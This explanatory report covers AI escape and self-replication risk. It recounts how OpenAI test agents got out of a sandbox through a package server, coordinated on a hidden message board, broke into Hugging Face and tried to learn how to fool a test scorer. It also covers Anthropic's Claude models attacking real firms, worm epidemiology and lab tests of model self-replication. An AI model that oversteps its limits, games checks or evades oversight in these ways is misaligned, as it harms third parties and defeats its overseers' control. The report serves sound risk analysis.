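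As their main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the information so that few people know all of it. At the lower levels this mostly means good security habits. At the top two levels, they think a lab might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and they expect this to hurt productivity more than weight security would. They leave each organisation to decide whether the protection justifies that loss.

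For the risk of an AI spreading by itself, a stolen idea is much less immediately dangerous than stolen weights, because the thief still needs hardware and time to train a model. But the theft could help other developers catch up with the leading lab sooner, and a developer with weaker security could end up with a dangerous system. Protecting the leading lab's weights would not prevent a lapse at that second developer.

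### Two incidents in October 2026

Security failures at Anthropic and OpenAI became public within about two weeks of each other in October 2026. Neither company has found signs that anyone took its weights.

The intruders at Anthropic were researchers from Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, adds that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral then turned to commercial tools that Anthropic used for sales and administration. The 12-hour figure seems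 to exclude those earlier days.

The researchers reached meeting notes, salary details and staff chat messages about advanced models. Anthropic said they did not reach the weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

Cathedral described the intrusion as a wake-up call for American business and said weaknesses in ordinary office software could threaten even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws in return for a reward. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem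 and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The intrusion fits RAND's warning about suppliers. It is also consistent with the idea that layered defenses work, since the office systems were breached but the weights stayed out of reach. But Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, so nobody learned how far a hostile intruder might have gone. And although the weights were safe, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would expect messages about advanced models to contain valuable ideas.

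The OpenAI case concerns an alleged insider. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recording device on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco where people often discussed confidential research and product plans. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded an engineer coming in and checking behind the television. Officers arrested the engineer on 9 October.

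The engineer, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, pleaded not guilty in November to a single charge of intercepting spoken communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had originally paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son. His lawyer said his wife had left because of a visa problem and planned to return. He is not charged with working for a government, and the complaint includes no explanation of what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

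According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. A hidden microphone would be a poor way to steal weights, but it could pick up an unreleased training method in a few minutes, and a hardware limit on the company's network would not have prevented that.

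## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to do either. This is probably the best-documented escape by an AI system, because OpenAI published a long account of the events and its own mistakes, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

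### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out several protections included in the versions its customers use. These included the classifiers that block dangerous hacking work, the usual system prompt (standing instructions on how to behave) and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. OpenAI had also made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they did not cover these tests.

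The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from a server inside its own network. That server could reach the internet to download the packages, and it became the agents' main way out.

Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a small part. Most of the activity came from a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

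### Warning signs from May to July

The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get the files through the package server, and left a file there when it did. Four days later another agent wrote a note on the server asking others to upload a different file it needed. Agents on other tasks found notes like this and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board.

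An OpenAI team saw some of the message board activity and forbidden internet use in late May. The leaders who handled the 5 July security incident still did not know about the board or its significance.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the network. The staff on call correctly traced it to the hacking test and could see that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other systems, but they advised against stopping the test as unnecessary. The technical report doesn't give their reasons, but the alert may have looked harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce strange network activity.

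The agents carried on for another week, until the server broke down under the load late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had taken full control of the server. This time the responders took it offline. They removed the login all the agents had shared, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's developer. A rebuilt server was running on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

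Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but it didn't change the research model. OpenAI had trained that model while the board and the internet route existed, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs and found that agents' unauthorised sharing of data had risen sharply as training went on. The research model could therefore start a new board without having read the old one.

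### The break-in

At 00:06 GMT on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. By that evening, they had a new message board on the rebuilt server. The next day, they took over a computer rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for further attacks.

Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server leak some of its secrets. By late afternoon they were running their own commands there.

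Over the weekend the agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle datasets for the live site. In less than 13 hours they went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters, or groups of linked servers. They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they opened a draft change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never became part of the product.

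Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by an autonomous AI system. The company's staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events with the help of an open-weight model, but did not know which model had carried out the attack.

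### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

By then agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also broke out of an isolated program onto the server underneath it and created another administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

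On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its systems were broken into. OpenAI told the public the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

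During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was off, but they then found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to find everything, even though it was searching its own hardware during what it calls a whole-of-company response.

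### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had sought test solutions in Hugging Face's production database. Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that most of the agents already had their flags, because they had worked out from public code how the test generates them. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which says a correct flag counts only if the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

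Two outside groups, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly seeking task solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and the researchers had no time to check its work closely. They estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

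Impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to find the board and join in.

Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding their instructions, and that ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. But OpenAI quotes one agent that saw others running commands on Hugging Face's machines and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." In another case, an agent vetoed a fellow agent's proposal to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access, on the grounds that the email would manipulate a real person.

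According to both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and escaped as a step towards that. The last condition of the strong claim, that the system acts against its developer's wishes, is easier to meet than talk of "rogue AI" suggests, since a model can meet it without wanting to be free. However, an agent with such a narrow aim has no obvious reason to set up copies of itself around the world.

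### Was one lapse enough?

At least seven things went wrong. For each, the right-hand column gives a rough judgement of what would have happened if it alone had gone right.

| Lapse | Would the break-in still have happened? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI connected its test agents to a server that could reach the internet | Probably not, since this was their main way out |
| The team that saw the warning signs in late May did not get them to the right people | Perhaps not, if those people had understood them |
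| Responders let the test continue on 27 June | Perhaps, since OpenAI might have repaired the server and restarted, as it did in July |
| OpenAI restarted hacking tests on 7 July | No, since the attack came from tests that ran after the restart |
| Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the tests | Probably not, if someone had acted on their alerts |
| OpenAI failed to detect the agents' internet use from 8 to 19 July | In part, since earlier detection would have cut it short |
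| Hugging Face had unknown flaws in its data processing, and some users had exposed their logins | Not there, though agents might have attacked another company |

No single lapse in the table was enough to cause the break-in. The flaws in the package server gave agents a way out, but people also had to miss or misread the agents' activity for weeks. Most of the lapses were nearly necessary, so OpenAI could probably have prevented the break-in by avoiding just one of them, which is how layered security should work.

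OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is probably right, but the staff on call in June also received an alert, understood where it came from and let the test continue. OpenAI has since made a change that may matter as much as the monitoring. It told responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

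Several of the lapses also seem to have had one cause, OpenAI's assumption that an agent in a sandbox could not do much harm. Given that assumption, it made sense to switch off safeguards, leave the agents' reasoning unmonitored and resume the test two days after finding a hijacked server. One mistake weakened several defences together, as when a stolen administrator's account opens every layer. If a wrong assumption counts as a lapse, the claim that one lapse is enough fits this case better than the table suggests.

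### Actions can escape without the weights

The technical report doesn't describe any weights being transferred out of OpenAI or any model setting up a copy of itself anywhere. It doesn't expressly rule out either event or state whether the agents ever got close to the weights. But everything in it is consistent with the simpler explanation that the research model ran on OpenAI's processors throughout and sent its commands over the internet.

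The agents installed a small script on Hugging Face's machines. Every five seconds it looked for new instructions, carried them out and uploaded the results. The 41 hijacked workers were running this script, not copies of the model, though someone who saw only Hugging Face's side might have called its spread from worker to worker replication. Crawley and Tanaka's strict test counts only active agents that can help add more. By that test, the population outside OpenAI and R were both zero.

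OpenAI could therefore end the incident by halting its own computers, though it was slow to do so. Halting them would have worked even if the agents had reached a hundred other companies, because any scripts left behind would have sat idle without further instructions. But OpenAI could not have shut down a copy of the weights running elsewhere.

Actions that escape containment can still have lasting effects. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Even if OpenAI had deleted every copy of the earlier agents' model, the later agents would still have found the keys.

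Agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert that led to the shutdown, so a model with other aims might have had that long to act. That is slightly longer than Mandiant's ten-day median for ordinary organisations, and long enough to move a terabyte even under a limit of 10 megabits per second. This compares only the times. The largest transfer whose size OpenAI gives was a 731-megabyte test dataset, which the agents were bringing in. They held their highest privileges inside OpenAI for just a few hours on the last day.

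### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic became the second major AI lab that month to disclose that its models had attacked real organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*).

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have got onto the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. All six involved hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of anything to get online.

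Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The four went as follows:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had tried and failed to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four separate runs it recognised that the company was real and kept going. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
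- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get into that company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

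In its first report, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models and said Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew much of that in a later assessment. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was beyond doubt. In a simulated exercise based on these incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

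These cases differ from OpenAI's in ways that matter for uncontrolled spread. Each run involved a single agent, with no message board and no attempt to hide. Anthropic also said that in the first three incidents Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape. OpenAI's report contains no similar statement. In the PyPI case, as at Hugging Face, the code that reached other machines was an ordinary program, not the model.

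The detection record is worse. Although Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, the two companies that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. It has since searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Other incidents did not depend on a mistaken internet connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. In October Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

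### How bad was it?

The July incident went roughly as people who had long warned about loss of control had predicted. A developer confined a capable model, and the model got out in a way the developer hadn't known was possible and attacked a third party. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system had designed and successfully carried out, and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls critics who used to say that AI would be dangerous only if companies could "magically" get vast computing power. Companies have since obtained it by ordinary means. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its models are reaching a level that could allow real loss of control. It paused some training, and in late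 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold.

The incident can also be read as one in which the damage was limited and people stopped the models with familiar methods. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Defenders replaced credentials, rebuilt servers and halted the runs, and no agent came back from outside. The safeguards that OpenAI had switched off also seem to work. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and system prompt.

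Each reading is accurate about a different part of the chain. The incident is strong evidence that a lapse can happen at a leading lab and that a model can act outside its sandbox for days. It provides no evidence that a model can find hardware, run on it and multiply, because none of the models tried. The reassuring reading also depends a good deal on luck in what the agents were trying to do. They had administrative access inside Hugging Face, where people all over the world download AI models, and they used it mainly to look for clues about a test.

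It also depends on a company that could switch the model off still holding the weights. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones with public weights, to reach similar abilities soon. If agents running on a public-weights model got out of control on someone else's computer, the developer couldn't stop them by shutting down its own servers.

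## How earlier computer worms spread and were stopped

As far as anyone knows, no AI model has yet spread across the internet by copying itself, but much simpler programs have. A computer worm runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other machines, while a virus has to attach itself to another program. Researchers measured several worms as they spread, and the results are the best evidence of how quickly software can multiply in the real world and how well people cope with it.

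### Four outbreaks

The doubling times for Morris and Conficker below are rough calculations from other figures.

| Worm | Machines infected | Doubling time | Time to peak | What contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 3,000 to 6,000, or 5–10% of the internet | Perhaps 80 minutes | Probably under a day | Software fixes and disconnection |
| Code Red, 2001 | More than 359,000 | About 37 minutes | About 14 hours | Its own programmed stop, then patches |
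| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | About 10 minutes | It ran out of targets |
| Conficker, 2008 | Millions, perhaps 15 million | About 90 minutes on the first day | About two years | Defenders cut it off from its authors |

Robert Morris released the first of these worms at about 5 p.m. on 2 November 1988. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) lists the universities and laboratories it reached that night. Nobody measured its doubling time, but going from one infected machine to several thousand takes about 12 doublings. If the worm peaked by 9 a.m. the next day, it doubled every 80 minutes on average. Administrators soon noticed it because copies built up on the same machines until some of those machines crashed.

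Programmers at Berkeley published the first fixes within 12 hours of the worm's discovery. But many sites had disconnected themselves for safety, which slowed the spread of the fixes. A warning that Spafford emailed at 8:18 a.m. did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. that day. Most machines were back online within a week, and the last recorded infection attempts came in early December.

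The first version of Code Red barely spread, because every copy tried the same list of addresses. A week later, on 19 July 2001, a nearly identical version appeared in which each copy chose its own random addresses. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours. The worm stopped spreading at midnight GMT because its author had programmed it to. The table gives its doubling time as 37 minutes. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) estimated a faster growth rate from one organisation's records, equivalent to doubling about every 23 minutes.

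Slammer spread roughly a hundred times faster than Code Red. It fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm did nothing except spread, but its traffic knocked out cash machines and disrupted flights.

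Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by normal standards. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) concluded that the blocking relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the number of infections. The worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

### Why exponential growth ends

A worm can double only while it keeps finding new machines. The saturation curve, also called logistic growth, describes what happens as targets run out:

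dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of infected machines, K is the total number of vulnerable machines, including those already infected, and r is the initial growth rate. The term 1 − N/K is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. At first it is close to 1, so growth is exponential. Once half are infected, half of the vulnerable machines the worm reaches already have it, so each copy produces new infections at half the original rate.

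For Slammer, K was about 75,000. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives r = 0.693/8.5, or about 0.082 per second (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Starting from one machine, the solution is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

| Time since release | Doubling without limit | Saturation curve | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 133 | 133 | 0.2% |
| 90 seconds | 1,540 | 1,510 | 2% |
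| 120 seconds | 17,800 | 14,400 | 19% |
| 150 seconds | 205,000 | 54,900 | 73% |
| 180 seconds | 2.4 million | 72,700 | 97% |

The two columns are nearly the same for the first 90 seconds. Someone who extended that trend to three minutes would have predicted 2.4 million infections, more than 30 times the actual number. But only 2% of the vulnerable machines were infected at 90 seconds, so an observer then might have thought there was plenty of time.

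The real worm took longer than the equation predicts to reach 90%, because its copies filled the network connections they were using to spread. Early on, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 probes per second. At the peak, all of them together sent about 55 million per second, or roughly 730 each if 75,000 were active. A shortage of anything a worm needs, including bandwidth, can therefore slow its growth.

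### When removal beats growth

Now suppose that defenders clean infected machines at a constant rate m. The equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − mN

While N is much smaller than K, the population changes at the rate (r − m)N, so it shrinks if m is greater than r. If r is greater, the population grows until it levels off at K(1 − m/r). For example, if m is half of r, half of the vulnerable machines stay infected indefinitely. The ratio r/m is the reproduction number, R, so the population grows only if R exceeds 1.

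A copy survives for 1/m on average, so defenders win if that time is less than 1/r. For Slammer, 1/r was about 12 seconds, too short for any human response. For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues' growth rate of 1.8 per hour gives a limit of about 33 minutes, still too short for people to discover the problem, understand it and then find the affected machines.

This version of the equation assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the worm again. That was true of Code Red. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but it often came back while the owner was still installing the patch. Patching lasts longer than cleaning because it takes the machine out of K. It also lowers r for a worm that picks addresses at random, since fewer of its probes find a vulnerable machine.

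Code Red provided a test of this when it became active again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues found that its growth rate had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour, and they inferred that people had patched more than half of the vulnerable machines. If the average copy had stayed active for an hour, patching alone would have cut R from 1.8 to 0.7 and ended the outbreak. But copies stayed active longer, and the worm infected about 275,000 machines that day.

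A direct survey by Moore, Shannon and Brown was less encouraging. They tested a random sample of the machines infected in July, and only 32% had the patch by the end of the month, despite heavy news coverage. The figure rose to 64% only after the worm returned.

### Conficker, which outlived its authors' control

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Conficker would later use and warned that someone might build a worm around it, according to CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*. The worm broke out four weeks later. In *Hybrid Epidemics*, Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2015) studied its first day, when it infected about 430,000 internet addresses, and concluded that it would have died out if it had relied on random probing alone.

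Their figures allow a rough calculation of R. A copy sent about 8 probes a minute and stayed active for 156 minutes on average, so it sent about 1,290 probes. A bug limited its random choices to 2^30 addresses, or about 1.07 billion. If every probe had been random, each copy would have found, on average,

1,290 × 430,000 / 2^30 ≈ 0.52

new victims. But Conficker also tried machines on the same network and on neighbouring ones, which tend to run similar software. With those included, the estimates imply that R was about 2.2 early in the day and that the worm doubled about every 90 minutes. Defenders would have had to cut the average survival time to about 70 minutes to stop it. That explains why Zhang and colleagues found that a cut from 156 minutes to 120 would have made little difference to the size of the outbreak.

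Removal was less successful than the 156-minute figure suggests, because Zhang and colleagues counted a machine as recovered once they saw no more probes from it that day. Many owners had probably just switched their computers off for the night.

Every day, machines infected with Conficker tried to contact 250 newly generated web addresses, and the worm's creators needed to own only one of them to send new instructions. An alliance of companies and researchers called the Conficker Working Group tried to register or block all 250 each day. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the group mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the creators update part of the botnet. The new version raised the number of possible addresses to 50,000 a day, which made blocking them much harder, and it could also pass updates directly between infected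 machines. The creators used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people before the defenders shut them out.

Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reports that more than 6 million machines were still infected a year later. "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died," said Rodney Joffe, who chaired the working group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*.

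Asghari and colleagues tracked Conficker infections until 2014. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by about 37% a year in the median country. Six years after the worm appeared, nearly a million machines still had it. Countries with national clean-up campaigns did no better than the others. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions on which Conficker ran, so its victims were apparently slower than other people to replace or upgrade their computers.

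Conficker may have persisted partly because nobody tried very hard to remove it. Internet providers may have ignored it because nobody controlled it any longer. Two North American providers did warn their customers, but some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Conficker is therefore good evidence that millions of owners will not clean their machines promptly when the danger seems remote, but weaker evidence of what people would do in an emergency.

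### How far the comparison with AI holds

These worms are mixed evidence for the claim, sometimes made by people who worry about AI, that nobody can switch off software once it has spread. The Morris worm was gone in about a month, and restarting a computer cleared Code Red and, according to IT World Canada, Slammer.

Size is the most obvious difference. At 119 gigabytes, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is nearly 300 million times as large as Slammer, which fit in a single packet. Sending the model takes 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. A model that had to send its weights over such connections could not double its number of copies every few seconds. But Conficker took about 90 minutes to double, and a model with a fast connection could in principle match that if it found new machines quickly enough.

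An AI model that probed addresses at random would hardly ever find a machine it could spread to. In the equation, K would be the number of machines that are both open to attack and powerful enough to run the model, which is far smaller than the number of home computers running Windows. The model would have to choose its targets intelligently, as Conficker did very crudely when it tried neighbouring machines.

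A capable AI would have other advantages that no worm had. Code Red and Slammer each used a single flaw, and the Morris worm used a few fixed methods, so patching steadily reduced K. Conficker began spreading through USB drives and shared folders only after its authors released an update in December 2008. An AI that could discover new flaws would keep adding to K by itself, and patches for flaws it had already used would matter less. It could also correct its own mistakes. The first Code Red failed because of a small programming error, and a human author had to release a working version. Conficker's authors also had to write each new version themselves and, from early 2009, get it past the blockade.

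The blockade worked because Conficker's copies depended on instructions from outside, as did the scripts that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's machines. A full copy of a model could generate its own instructions. To stop many such copies, defenders would have to find the machines running them or cut off the machines' power or network connections. Conficker's history suggests that defenders are worst at finding and cleaning infected machines.

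Rohlf suggests several reasons why large worms became rarer after the 2000s. Software flaws became too valuable to spies and criminals to waste on attacks so easy to notice, companies installed patches faster, and defenders got better at detecting and stopping outbreaks. The machines on the internet also became more varied, so a single flaw exposed fewer of them. These changes would hinder an AI too, although they have not ended botnets such as Kimwolf, which runs on household devices. The variety of machines should be less of an obstacle to an attacker that can adapt to each system it meets.

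Rohlf argued in 2024 that AI agents would struggle to break into remote systems because they could not study them closely enough. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face's systems. Rohlf also argued that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and that argument has held up better. But Code Red, Slammer and Conficker all used flaws that Microsoft had patched about three weeks, six months and four weeks earlier, respectively, and too few people had installed the patches. AI that finds flaws faster will not help much against a fast-spreading attacker unless the fixes also reach people's machines faster.

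## Laboratory tests of AI self-replication, 2023 to 2026

Whether each copy of an AI would make more than one further copy depends partly on how often a model succeeds when it tries to copy itself. Researchers began to measure this in 2023. They first tested single skills, and have since watched models break into one machine after another, but they had always made those machines easy to attack.

### From single skills to whole copies

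The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from a 2023 paper by Megan Kinniment and colleagues, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It means an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems in the outside world. The researchers gave four simple agents 12 tasks that such an AI might face, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

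A team at Fudan University in Shanghai then tested the copying step as a whole. In December 2024 it reported on two open-weight models that each had ten tries at setting up a working copy of itself. According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*, Meta's model succeeded in 50% of its tries and Alibaba's in 90%. The team's larger study of March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. Bigger models did better, with the success rate rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. But the researchers had given each model access to the machine it was to copy itself onto, so the models had to install software but not break in.

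In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested the parts of self-replication separately. Its RepliBench, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing a model on new hardware and keeping it there. The researchers concluded that the five frontier models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the parts and were improving quickly. According to the institute's figures, cited by Air and colleagues, success at replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But a model that scores well on each part may still fail to replicate, since failing at one stage is enough to stop it.

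In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", because one of the two studies they considered suggested that AI systems had this ability and the other suggested that they did not. The review came out in October 2026 but covers only systems available by mid-2025, so it leaves out the two most informative experiments.

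### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together. In each run, they prompted an agent on one machine to break into another and install a working copy of a model and its harness there. The target machine hosted a website with a single planted flaw. The agent knew the target's name but had to find the flaw itself, and no person helped it.

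The researchers tracked each run through eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the website, obtaining login details, logging in, and gaining administrator rights. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model, and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Success in those runs | Success in all runs |
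|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 19% | 7% |
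| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% | 27% |

The best-known result, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, comes from a test in which Claude installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so the researchers had both Claude and GPT install Qwen. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

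Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months because the three versions got better at installing and running a large model on an unfamiliar machine, which is ordinary engineering work, and not because they got better at hacking. Opus 4 already broke into the target in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but it usually failed to get the copied model working. The perfect break-in record of Opus 4, a model from May 2025, also suggests that the target was weak.

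The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 47%, and the interval for GPT-5.4 is slightly wider. The two models' identical 33% scores are therefore weak evidence that they are equally good at the task.

### Copies that make copies

A worm needs copies that can themselves spread. To test this, Air and colleagues saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and set them to attack a second target with a different flaw, then did the same with a third. They call each step a hop. The success rate was 19% on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

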